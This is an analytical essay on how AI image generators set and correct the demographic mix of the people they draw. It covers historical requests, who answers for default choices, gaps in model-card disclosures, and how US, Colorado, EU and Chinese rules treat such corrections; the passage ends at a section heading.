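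A system works better if it decides what kind of request the user has made before changing anything. For each characteristic, it would follow the user's words if they specify it. If they don't, but the request refers to a known group, place or period, it would use what the record supports. It would apply the developer's default only when neither applies. Gemini would then have shown a white veterinarian when a user asked for one, white men as the founders, and a range of people as dog walkers.

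Several tools already work roughly this way. Friedrich and colleagues asked a language model, Llama 3, several times which genders and races suited a prompt, then added the majority answer to the prompt. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, this scored higher on precision, recall and F1 than random steering or Firefly. *KG-FairDiff* (2026) looks up cultural context in a store of about 1,200 facts, and accepts a rewritten prompt only if it brings the demographic mix closer to the target and keeps the user's meaning. In *Fact-or-Fair*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) separate questions of fact from open ones and prove a trade-off between factuality and fairness, so a system has to identify which one a request calls for.

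Context can also call for fewer white people than the default shows. Baum and Villasenor point out that street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo should look different. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) compared generated people with American census data for prompts that named a surname, a job or a place. With Google's Imagen 4 Fast, about 31% of the people shown would have had to belong to a different racial group for the pictures to match the census data. The model showed too few Black people for every prompt where their census share was above 5%. Across the models tested, the largest gaps were for surnames and places where more than 40% of people are Black. A developer that switches off its correction whenever a prompt contains context would leave these errors in place.

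### Medieval peasants, modern stagings and present-day armies

The rule gives no clear answer when historical records are sparse. Friedrich and colleagues treat the race of a "medieval european peasant" as fixed, which is probably close to the truth for most villages. It fits less well for a port in Sicily or southern Spain, where trade, conquest and slavery had brought people from Africa and the Middle East. For *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) built a dataset of 30,000 generated images of people in past periods. They concluded that they couldn't establish a reliable factual baseline for so many periods, regions and activities, so they used GPT-4o's estimates instead. Their earliest period was the seventeenth century, and they could check the estimates against real statistics only for education, farming and work since the nineteenth.

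A developer can still avoid large errors. Suppose that one in a hundred people in a medieval town had African ancestry. A generator that never showed such a person would understate their share by one percentage point, while one that gave equal shares to four racial groups would overstate it by 24. The uncertainty is also much greater for race than for gender. About half of medieval peasants were women, so a generator that draws only men needs correcting however it handles race.

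A modern staging of an old play raises a different difficulty, because the picture shows actors. In a scene from a new production of *Hamlet*, they can be of any race even though the prince is Danish. Shaw, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention*, use the musical *Hamilton*, in which people of colour play the American founders, to dispute Google's idea that some cases clearly should not show a range of people. But audiences don't accept every departure from history. Wang and colleagues count it as a failure that Gemini suggested the white British actor Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of China's last emperor. Someone who welcomes *Hamilton* but rejects that suggestion can't be relying on accuracy alone. They are probably also making a judgement about justice, because white actors have long taken Asian roles while few leading roles went to Asian actors.

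When a request could mean either a historical scene or a production, the system can offer both. Shaw and colleagues built an interface that searches Wikipedia for controversies about a subject and proposes several ways to picture it, with reasons, before it draws anything. Twenty-nine people made collages with this interface and with one that silently added diversity to prompts. They gave diversity as a reason for choosing an image 48% of the time with the Wikipedia interface and 28% of the time with the other, and often found the silently added diversity inauthentic. This suggests that users welcome variety more when they can see why it is there, though the study was small and few people would want to read about controversies before every picture.

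If a user asks for "a soldier" without naming a country or period, the developer's default can apply. If the user names a present-day army, the request has a real reference population, and showing equal shares of every racial group would be clearly inaccurate for the Japanese army, for example. Gender is harder to decide. Most armies are mainly male, but many include women, so no single picture of a female soldier is false in the way that a picture of a female US founder is. A developer that shows women more often than they serve is making the same choice as with engineers, between depicting the profession as it is and depicting a more equal one. A picture of men and women drafted into the American army during the Vietnam War would be false, because only men were drafted. If a user asks for one, the system would do best to draw it and mention that fact.

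## Who should answer for the choice

Every decision about a correction, from its target to the requests it covers, can leave someone with a complaint. A male nurse may notice that an image generator never draws nurses like him, and want to know who decided that and whether he can get it changed. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a court, a parliament, an employer or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. These can be informal, such as having to defend a decision in front of television cameras, but if no consequences are possible, the actor is only providing information and is not being held accountable.

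Bovens was writing about European public bodies, but the definition also suits companies. Under it, publishing figures helps a forum do its work but isn't accountability unless someone has the job of examining them. Consulting people before a decision isn't accountability either, unless someone can also judge the decision afterwards.

Having to answer for an outcome also differs from causing it, deserving blame for it or being legally liable for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) separates causal responsibility from blameworthiness, and a person can have one without the other. Someone paid to rate pictures may, without doing anything wrong, have helped train a model to depict nurses as young women. A chief executive may have to explain someone else's mistake. Liability depends on the law, and a company can owe people an explanation for something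 legal.

### A hospital advert

Suppose a hospital wants an advert for a new clinic. A freelance designer types "a friendly nurse" into an image generator, gets twelve pictures and uses four of them. All four show young white women. At this hospital, a fifth of the nurses are men and half of the nurses are not white.

| Who | What they knew | What they could have changed | What they gained | What they bear |
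|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's executives | The default mix for nurses, if they asked for it | The target, or the release date | Revenue | Little, unless there is a scandal |
| Staff who write the tuning instructions | The wording, and perhaps the test results | The wording, within limits set by managers | A salary | The risk of public blame |
| Annotators, who rate pictures for training | Only the pictures they rated | Almost nothing individually | A fee | Little |
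| The hospital's managers (the deployer) | The four pictures and their own staff | The advert | Cheap publicity | Complaints from nurses and patients |
| The designer | All twelve pictures | Which pictures to use, and whether to ask for more | A fee and some saved time | Perhaps a lost client |
| People who see the advert | Only the advert | Nothing | News of the clinic | Possibly a false idea of who nurses are |
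| Nurses | Nothing until the advert appeared | Nothing | Nothing | Being left out or stereotyped |

Probably no one in the table knew both the default mix for nurses and the makeup of the hospital's staff. The developer can measure the default mix but knows nothing about this hospital, and the hospital's managers know their own staff but have seen only four pictures. The nurses have the most at stake and had no influence on the result.

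No one can tell from the advert alone who caused the skew. If three of the twelve pictures showed men, a designer who picked four at random would pick no men about a quarter of the time. If all twelve showed women, the default might still have been reasonable, because a generator that drew men 20% of the time would return twelve women in about 7% of batches. An investigator would need the eight rejected pictures and several hundred new ones.

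Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, named this difficulty the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson thinks the two usual solutions, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the whole group, distort what responsibility means. He would instead ask, roughly, whether each person contributed to the outcome (a causal test) and whether they did so knowingly and freely (a volitional test).

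Annotators do not clearly meet either test. If a developer employed 1,000 of them, each with a slight preference for pictures of young nurses, removing any one would take away 0.1% of the ratings and barely change the pictures, even though the ratings together shifted the model. The annotators also would not know which groups their ratings would favour. The manager who designed the rating task, by contrast, would have chosen the annotators, written their instructions and been able to check the combined ratings for a skew.

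Everyone can also excuse themselves by blaming the model. A user can even ask it to explain itself. Snyder reports in *ChatGPT made pictures of 1,125 people at work* that ChatGPT depicted several Black, Asian and Latino people as white. When asked about its assumptions, it often described male gender or light skin as a "neutral" choice. Such an answer may sound like a justification, but ChatGPT generated it on request, and it doesn't record why OpenAI left the default as it was. ChatGPT also can't face consequences, so it can't be the actor in an accountability relationship.

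### Holding the company to account

The case for making the developer answer for its defaults is strong. It chose the default or chose to leave it alone, it earns money from the product, and only it can count the people in pictures across all its users. Bovens notes that holding a whole organisation to account has the practical advantage that outsiders don't have to find out which employee did what. A nurse with a complaint about the generator would not need to know whether a reward model or a line in the tuning instructions caused the problem.

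It is less clear to whom the company should answer. Bovens describes a problem of many eyes, in which one organisation faces several forums that apply different standards. A nurses' association may ask why so few of the nurses in the pictures are men, while an investor may ask whether the correction is losing customers. Customers can cancel their subscriptions, but most nurses are not customers. So if the market is the only forum, paying users have much more influence than the people depicted.

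Google's response after pausing Gemini's images of people in February 2024 is a useful test of informal accountability. Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024) describes a memo in which chief executive Sundar Pichai told staff that the results were unacceptable. He promised structural changes, updated product guidelines, a better launch process, more robust evaluations and red-teaming, and technical recommendations. He pledged to relaunch the service within weeks.

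Much of Bovens's definition fits. Google explained its conduct in public, journalists could question it, many people passed judgement, and the company was embarrassed and lost a feature. But Google decided how much to disclose, and neither journalists nor users could compel it to reveal who had approved the tuning or what tests that person had seen. The relaunch took about six months instead of weeks. Google announced better test sets and red-teaming with it, which cover part of Pichai's list, but structural changes inside a company are much harder for outsiders to confirm.

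Public pressure also works better against some errors than others. A picture of a Black Nazi soldier is absurd on its own, so one user can start a scandal by posting it. When a generator draws nearly every "person" as white, as Balestri found in 2026, each picture looks ordinary, and a critic needs hundreds of them to prove the skew. A company that answers only to public outrage therefore has much more reason to prevent absurd pictures than to correct a skewed average.

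Google also has an internal forum, the Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews test results before a launch to decide on release, according to Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025). Specialised teams outside the development team run some of the tests, including tests of "representation". A council that can delay a product can impose consequences on the people who built it. However, this one belongs to the company whose product it judges, and an outsider such as a nurse can't question it.

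A developer also can't answer for everything that happens to its pictures. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that its analysis of bias in DALL-E 3 covered only the moment of generation, not the context of use. People could reasonably ask OpenAI to justify the mix of nurses that DALL-E 3 drew by default, but a particular hospital should answer whether four young white women fairly represent it.

### What staff can foresee and what they can change

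If only the company is held accountable, the people who made a bad decision may face no consequences. Bovens considers individual accountability, in which each person answers for their own contribution, the most morally adequate approach. His example is medicine, where a disciplinary tribunal examines whether a particular doctor met professional standards. People who write tuning instructions generally have no comparable tribunal or binding professional code.

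They may also lack the authority to act on what they know. Margaret Mitchell, who founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team, made this argument about Gemini in Time in 2024. She said Google had not properly applied the lessons of AI ethics, in reply to some critics who had treated the failure as proof that work in the field was an embarrassment. She argues that before a release, a team should list the ways people are likely to use a system, including malicious ones, and ask what would be beneficial in each case. The team should then work through the likely errors, paying particular attention to groups that face discrimination.

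Mitchell thinks that Gemini's developers did the later part of this work fairly well, because they foresaw that the system might show too many white people. But they seem to have neglected to list the system's uses. Historical scenes would have been on that list, and the developers could then have built a step to work out whether a user wants a historical scene. She suggests that Google was more alert to a bias towards white people than to errors in historical scenes because that bias was an obvious public-relations risk.

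She suggests that the gap exists because people trained in social science, cognitive science or human–computer interaction tend to have less power in technology companies than engineers do. She presents this as a guess about Gemini, and she no longer worked at Google when it built the system. Her explanation is plausible, but the examples don't require it, because predicting that users will ask for the American founders takes no training in social science. Either no one had the job of thinking about such requests, or someone raised the problem and the launch went ahead. Different people would be responsible in each case, and only Google's internal records could show which one happened.

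Mitchell also writes that Google fired her and her co-lead after they produced a report warning of similar problems in language models. This is one side of a dispute with a former employer. But staff who expect to lose their jobs for objecting will object less often, and it would be unfair to blame an employee for a result they tried to prevent. A company that wants to hold individuals to account therefore needs a record of who made each decision and who advised against it.

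Without such a record, critics may blame whichever employee they can find. Bovens uses the term "collective accountability" for cases where a forum makes any one member of an organisation answer for the whole. He doubts that this is fair in large organisations, and contrasts a director who ordered secret bank accounts with a statistician who only processed data. An employee who adjusted one line of a tuning instruction is closer to the statistician, even if theirs is the only name the public knows.

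### Leaving the answer to users

A user who asks for a hundred white doctors has made the choice, which the developer mostly carries out. OpenAI pointed out in 2025 that people can also influence its defaults through personalisation settings or by stating the characteristics they want. On this view, users who accept the default share responsibility for the result because they could have changed it.

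The argument is weaker for a user who never thought about the matter. The designer could have typed "a male nurse", but had no way of knowing the default mix and may have assumed it was reasonable. In Thompson's terms, the designer contributed to the advert without fully knowing what they were doing. But ignorance is a poor excuse when the facts are easy to see. If all twelve pictures showed young white women, the designer, who was looking at them, could have noticed this with a moment's attention.

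How carefully a user should consider the demographics of a picture depends on how they plan to use it. Someone making a birthday card for a friend has little reason to ask whether the nurse on it is typical, and nobody else has much reason to demand an explanation. A hospital that puts its pictures on buses reaches thousands of people, knows who works on its wards, and has patients, employees and a board who can question it. Such users can reasonably answer for what they publish, even if they didn't set the default. The developer still has to explain the default, since many users never change their settings.

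### A say for the people depicted

Nurses bear much of the effect of how a generator draws nurses, which is a good reason to involve them in the choice. OpenAI's 2025 policy let individual public figures opt out of being depicted by its model, but nurses as a profession had no equivalent. An opt-out would not help most nurses anyway, because male nurses' complaint is that they are missing from the pictures, and removing more people would make that worse.

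A developer could instead invite nurses to help set the target, but this is consultation, which doesn't make the developer accountable on Bovens's definition. It can weaken accountability, because the company can answer later complaints by saying that nurses approved the plan. A panel that could block or amend the target would be a forum in Bovens's sense, because he counts the use of veto powers among the consequences an actor may face.

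If a panel of nurses decided how often male nurses appear in what an AI produces, its members would have to answer to other nurses for that choice. A company that picks its own panel can pick people who agree with it. Elections would avoid this but could leave minorities outvoted. If a fifth of a hospital's nurses were men, a panel of ten that mirrored them would have two men, and the other eight members could outvote them. The panel might need a rule that gives extra weight to whichever group a decision affects most.

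All this is much easier for the hospital than for the developer. The hospital can show its nurses the advert and ask whether it represents them, or use photographs of them instead of generated images. A developer whose model can depict thousands of occupations can't convene a panel for each. It could start with groups that have already complained and groups that rarely appear in its own test images.

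The four positions suit different decisions, so they conflict less than they appear to. The developer is best placed to explain the default, and the hospital to explain the advert. Employees can answer to the developer for their part in the default. Nurses are better suited to judging these decisions than to taking responsibility for them. One party's duty to explain doesn't cancel another's. The hospital could have rejected the four pictures, but that doesn't excuse the developer for a default that hardly ever shows a male nurse.

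Some companies may prefer to spread responsibility more widely. In an opinion piece for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the county privacy officer Chris Pahl recommends that legal, compliance, product and even marketing teams take part in managing bias. Involving more teams would bring more knowledge to the decision, but it would also divide responsibility among more people. Pahl's more specific advice avoids this problem. He wants product managers to be able to explain why they put certain measures of fairness first, and he urges companies not to keep such choices secret.

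### What developers have published since 2023

OpenAI and Google describe new models in public documents called system cards or model cards. These documents now disclose much less about the people in generated pictures than they did in March 2025.

| Model and date of its card | What the card discloses about who appears |
|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 (OpenAI, October 2023) | A section on bias, the policy of showing more varied groups, and scores for how well the system followed that policy |
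| 4o image generation (OpenAI, March 2025) | A section on bias, with shares by gender, race and skin tone, measures of variety and a test of historical accuracy |
| Imagen 4 (Google, May 2025) | That a specialised team tested "representation", without results |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image (Google, November 2025) | No demographic results |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, or Nano Banana 2 (Google, February 2026) | No demographic results |
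| ChatGPT Images 2.0 (OpenAI, April 2026) | No demographic results |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image (Google, June 2026) | No demographic results |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5 (OpenAI, September 2026) | No demographic results |

Even the fuller cards left important gaps. OpenAI gave no demographic target in either of its early cards, though it warned in both that its choices might not match the population of any particular culture or region. It also did not identify who had made those choices or explain how people outside the company could challenge them.

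The newer cards contain plenty of measurements. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI divided the results of its safety tests into nine policy areas, such as hate, violence and self-harm, and checked whether the differences from the previous model were statistically significant. The model showed an unsafe picture in response to 1.09% of prompts designed to produce one, compared with 1.64% for its predecessor. These tests measure how often individual pictures break a rule, so a hundred pictures of white doctors would presumably pass, because none of them breaks a rule on its own.

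Google's cards have a similar gap. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) both list "historically accurate scenes" among the things the models can produce. Neither card reports how often the people in such scenes have the right gender or race, which is what went wrong in 2024. The Flash Image card and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) mention an automatic rating of diversity, but it covers the style of "non-natural images", not the people in them. Both cards refer readers to a parent model's card for further details. For Flash Image, this is Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, whose table of safety results covers policy violations, the tone of refusals and unjustified refusals.

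A company may have run tests even if its card reports no results. Google DeepMind mentions evaluations of representation on its product page for Nano Banana 2, so it probably has findings that it left out of the card. OpenAI may have unpublished figures too. But unless OpenAI publishes later values for the two measures it chose in 2025 to track progress on gender, nobody outside the company can tell whether its planned improvements worked. Independent audits can't fully replace those values, because auditors use different prompts and their figures aren't comparable with OpenAI's.

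Few users would read such figures, but publishing them could still influence a developer. Bovens describes how school inspectors in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom put their detailed reports on the internet. He found little evidence that many parents acted on them, but head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public. A developer might feel the same obligation if it expected journalists and rivals to compare its figures every year.

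### What a usable record would contain

A nurse, journalist or regulator needs to know more than the current demographic mix of a model's outputs to question the developer's decision. The table gives invented entries for one prompt, "a nurse".

| Item | Example entry | A question it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Women and men in the same proportions as in the reference population | Why copy the profession and not show equal shares? |
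| Reference population | Registered nurses in the user's country, from the latest official figures | What happens in countries without such figures? |
| Characteristics | Gender is corrected; skin tone and age are measured but left alone | Why leave age alone if nearly every nurse looks under thirty? |
| Scope | Requests for a nurse that name no person, place or period | Does the rule also cover groups of nurses? |
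| Decision-maker | The vice president for image products, on 3 March 2026 | What test results did that person see? |
| Route for complaint | A public form, with a published reply within 30 days | How many complaints have led to a change? |

The developer should update the record, including the measured mix, whenever it releases a new model. Much of this would take little work, since software can log the figures automatically, as Nizam and Davis's system does. Because a developer could not write an entry for every possible prompt, it could publish a general rule and its exceptions.

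If a company objects that naming a decision-maker exposes that person to harassment, the public record can give only the job title. The name can stay in internal files, which a court or regulator could examine if necessary. Outsiders would still know which level of the company had approved the target, and it matters whether a vice president approved it or an engineer did so alone just before a launch.

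The format in which people learn about a model's defaults probably matters less than the content. *GLEaN* (Ding, 2026) compared two ways of informing people about the defaults of the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. One group saw portraits that blended many generated faces for each prompt, and the other saw a table of figures for gender and skin tone. People who saw the table felt slightly better informed, with an average rating of 3.84 against 3.60, but the difference could be due to chance. Trust in AI outputs and belief that AI treats groups equally also did not differ significantly between the two. A table is more practical for showing how many men there were, which is hard to judge from a blended face.

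People who don't use the product have to be able to complain about it, since most of the nurses affected may never have opened it. They should only have to describe what looked wrong, not prove a pattern. Measuring the share of men to within about five percentage points takes roughly 400 pictures, which is easy for the developer but a lot to ask of someone who has seen one advert on a bus. Someone with the authority to change the target should reply to each complaint.

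## What governments require

Governments can compel a developer to explain its choices. The United States, the European Union and China have all made rules about bias in AI. None of them specifies what share of generated CEOs should be women, but their rules still favour some demographic targets over others. A correction that helps a developer comply in one place can make it harder to comply in another.

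### What American agencies may buy

In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which limits the AI that federal agencies may buy. The order, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" among the practices it opposes as diversity, equity and inclusion, or DEI. Its main evidence is about images. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders, which matches Gemini's failure in 2024. Another refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but produced them for other races.

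The order sets two principles for the large language models that agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, prioritize historical accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs, unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

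Truth-seeking clearly applies to images of the founders, but someone who asks for a picture of "a CEO" isn't seeking a fact. Neutrality is harder to apply. If a developer sets women's share at 50% because it wants equal representation, it has intentionally built in a judgement, which an agency might call ideological. A developer that never examined its default hasn't done this, even if the default shows only men. The order therefore makes an uncorrected skew easier to defend than a deliberate correction. Brookings, a Washington think tank, questions what a ban on "ideological dogmas such as DEI" means in practice.

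A vendor can comply with the order's neutrality principle by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations, so a 50% target that would be unacceptable if hidden might be acceptable if published.

The order also defines a large language model as one that produces natural-language responses, which excludes models that only generate images, even though the order's examples include generated images. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) partly fills this gap. Russell Vought, who directs the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, issued this guidance on 11 December 2025 to tell agencies how to carry out the order. When agencies buy image tools, they should use the guidance "where practicable" to decide which documents to request.

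New contracts for language models must include the two principles, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. A vendor must supply at least an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to report outputs that violate the principles, and a model, system or data card. An agency can also request the results of bias tests and details of any changes made to satisfy another government, such as a state or the EU. If a vendor breaks the terms and refuses to fix the problem, the agency can end the contract, and the order makes the vendor pay for removing the model. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

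Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves. The guidance also sets no test for the demographics of outputs. The latest cards from OpenAI and Google give no demographic results for their image models, so an agency that requested only the minimum would learn nothing about how often those models draw women as CEOs.

### The federal challenge to state laws

The 2025 purchasing order said that the federal government should be hesitant to regulate how private companies' models work. A second order, Executive Order 14365, signed on the same day as Vought's guidance, went further. According to Tech Policy Press, it announced a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to "the truthful outputs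 of AI models". The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) notes that the order singled out Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act.

In July 2026, the FTC published a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which is open for comment until the end of that month and creates no new duties by itself. The FTC argues that companies market AI systems as trying to give the best and most accurate answer, and that customers believe them, so a company that secretly makes its system pursue something else may be deceiving those customers. Ordinary mistakes don't count as deception. The marketing trade publication PPC Land (2026) describes one example as a company that, without telling users, trains a model to correct what its developers consider "historical injustices" in the facts.

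Under the commission's draft, complying with a state law would not excuse a company for deceiving people. The commission argues that federal law overrides a conflicting state law by implication, a theory no court had tested when the draft appeared. Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reprints a passage in which the commission accepts that a company may avoid deceiving people by explaining what its model prioritises. PPC Land reports that a line in the terms of service would not be enough, and that the notice must be more prominent the further the system departs from what users expect.

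The draft is hard to apply to a picture of an invented CEO, because there is no accurate answer for the developer to suppress. The law firm ZwillGen argues in *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) that the FTC misunderstands what "accurate" means for AI systems. The National Consumer Law Center also objects, in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, to the idea that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. Stable Diffusion's pictures of engineers are a counterexample, since a moderate correction would make the pictures both more equal and more accurate. A hidden 50% target is more vulnerable to the FTC's argument, at least if users take the pictures as a guide to the profession.

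### Colorado's law and the lawsuit over it

Colorado's 2024 act required developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It exempted systems that widen an applicant pool to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

The act never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. According to the legal news site LawFuel (2026), the department argued that the act's provisions on diversity classified people unconstitutionally by their characteristics. On 27 April, a magistrate judge granted a joint request by xAI and Colorado to pause enforcement. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May.

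The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) mainly requires organisations to tell people when software has influenced a decision about them. It covers decisions on education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. If such a decision goes against someone, the organisation must explain the software's role within 30 days. The person can correct wrong data and ask for a human to review the decision, where that is commercially reasonable.

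The new law barely applies to image generators. It covers technology that processes personal data to help decide something about an individual. It excludes advertising and marketing, as well as general tools that generate content for consumers, provided that nobody markets or configures those tools for the covered decisions and their terms of use forbid that use. A company could put an AI-generated image of ten male CEOs on a Denver billboard without breaching the law. The FTC nevertheless named the revised law in its draft, and according to a footnote quoted by PPC Land, the revised law "poses many of the same concerns" as the original.

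The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and the attorney general must adopt detailed rules by then. He published an interim draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve more months. The attorney general had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", which Crenshaw considers too vague for businesses to rely on.

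The lawsuit may delay enforcement further. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was still suspended in October. PPC Land describes the suspension as an order that also covers laws amending the original, while ChatAI's *xAI vs. Colorado* (2026) describes it as a promise not to act against xAI. EPIC, a privacy group, thinks the replacement law may make some or all of xAI's claims moot, but the law firm McDermott, in *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*, expected xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the new law too.

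### The European Union: representative data for high-risk uses

Article 10 of the EU's 2024 AI Act regulates the data used to develop "high-risk" systems. These include software for recruitment, school admissions, credit scoring and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Developers, which the Act calls "providers", must use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used.

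Providers must check the data for biases that could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and must take steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The requirement that the data be "sufficiently representative" implies something close to a proportional target, based on the people whom the system will assess, but it leaves room for judgement. If 2% of applicants belong to a small ethnic group, a recruiter's software may need more than 2% of its training examples from that group to judge its members accurately.

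Article 10 does not cover an ordinary image generator, because generating a picture of a CEO is not a high-risk use. It could apply if a company made the generator part of a recruitment system that assesses candidates, but not if the company only used it to illustrate a brochure.

Other parts of the Act do apply to large image models. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation that covers any methods they use to detect identifiable biases in their data. They must give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request but don't have to publish it. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess systemic risks, and the Act's preamble mentions harmful bias and discrimination as a source of such risks. None of these duties specifies the demographic mix of people in a model's images.

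Article 10 of the Act was originally due to apply to uses such as recruitment from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments backed 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay does not affect an ordinary image generator, because Article 10 would not cover it under either timetable.

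### Why discrimination law fits poorly

Under Article 10, existing discrimination law determines which biases matter. The main EU directives cover sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. The longer list in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also includes language, political opinion, property and birth.

These laws usually concern how an organisation treats some people compared with others. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse than another person in a similar situation because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying a rule that looks neutral but puts a group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. Neither definition fits well when an image generator produces ten pictures of male CEOs, because the user has received the pictures and a woman who hopes to run a company has not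 asked the generator for anything.

*Generative Discrimination* (2024), by Philipp Hacker, Brent Mittelstadt, Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius and Sandra Wachter, separates demeaning or abusive outputs from outputs that represent groups inadequately, such as those of a system that mostly draws white men in important jobs. The paper classes unbalanced content as a legally hard case because a court can judge an abusive picture on its own, but an imbalance appears only across many outputs. It proposes that the EU require testing and auditing, do more to reduce bias in training data, and hold both providers and deployers liable for discriminatory outputs.

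A discrimination claim can succeed without an identifiable victim. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice found direct discrimination by Feryn, a Belgian company whose director had said publicly that it would not hire immigrants as fitters. No rejected applicant had come forward, but the court reasoned that such a statement could discourage people from applying. An image generator that draws male CEOs differs from Feryn because its images don't announce any employer's hiring policy. Gender claims face a further obstacle because the EU directive on equal access to goods and services excludes media and advertising content.

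### China: a list of characteristics without a target

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* took effect in August 2023 and apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires effective measures against discrimination based on ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age, occupation and health, among other characteristics. This duty covers algorithm design, the choice of training data, model training and the running of the service. It therefore applies directly to ordinary image generators, unlike Article 10 of the EU's AI Act.

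China's list includes region and occupation, which the EU's main lists don't, but it omits sexual orientation. The list ends with a word meaning "and so on", so the authorities could add to it, but a developer that checked only the named characteristics would not test how its model depicts same-sex couples.

The measures don't define discrimination in a set of pictures or specify a target. They also require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and to improve the accuracy and diversity of training data. Accuracy and diversity can conflict when real workforces are unequal. The Cyberspace Administration of China shares enforcement with other ministries and can order a provider to correct its service.

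In a 2024 technical document, a Chinese standards committee told providers to test their systems with at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank and pass at least 90% of them. The questions cover several risks, including discrimination. A provider that judges the answers one at a time could miss a skewed default, as OpenAI could with its safety tests.

### How the rules compare

| Rule | Who bears the duty | Characteristics | Implied target | Enforcer |
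|---|---|---|---|---|
| US purchasing order and guidance | Vendors selling language models to federal agencies | Mainly race and sex | Historical accuracy, and no hidden ideological adjustment | The agency that buys the model |
| FTC draft statement | Companies that market AI systems | None listed | What users reasonably expect, presumed to be accuracy | The FTC |
| Colorado's new law | Developers and deployers of software that influences major decisions | None listed for its notices | None for generated pictures | The state attorney general |
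| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Providers of high-risk systems | Those in EU discrimination law | Data that represent the people affected | National authorities |
| China's Article 4 | Providers of generative AI to the public | Eight named, with others possible | No discrimination, without a required mix | The Cyberspace Administration and other ministries |

### Ten images of a CEO in three jurisdictions

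Suppose a user asks for ten images of a CEO and gets ten white men. The developer then adds a correction that produces five women and five men of several races, but doesn't tell users about it.

In the United States, no federal rule requires the developer to change the original ten outputs. Correcting them carries more legal risk than leaving them alone. An agency buying the tool could treat the correction as a hidden ideological judgement, and the FTC could argue that it misleads customers who expected a realistic set. Publishing the demographic target would weaken both complaints. Colorado's new law would apply only if someone used the system to help make decisions such as which applicants to interview.

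Both sets are probably lawful in the EU. Article 10 doesn't apply, and a complainant would struggle to show that either set treated a particular person worse. If an employer used the set of ten white men in a job advert that discouraged women from applying, a court might consider the advert alongside other evidence, and the employer would be the more likely defendant.

The original set of ten men would be hardest to defend under China's rules, which give the provider a direct duty to prevent discrimination by sex and ethnicity. But Article 4 doesn't make clear whether producing ten men breaches that duty or whether including five women would satisfy it. A proportional target for ethnicity would also look very different in China, where over 90% of the population is Han Chinese. The set of five men and five women might solve the gender problem and still look foreign to most Chinese users.

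None of these authorities could establish a generator's default from ten pictures. If a generator aimed for the 11% share of women among Fortune 500 chief executives and chose each person independently, about 31% of batches of ten would show only men. If it aimed for the 33% share among all American chief executives, about 2% would. A regulator would need a much larger sample to enforce either target.

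### Should a state set the mix?

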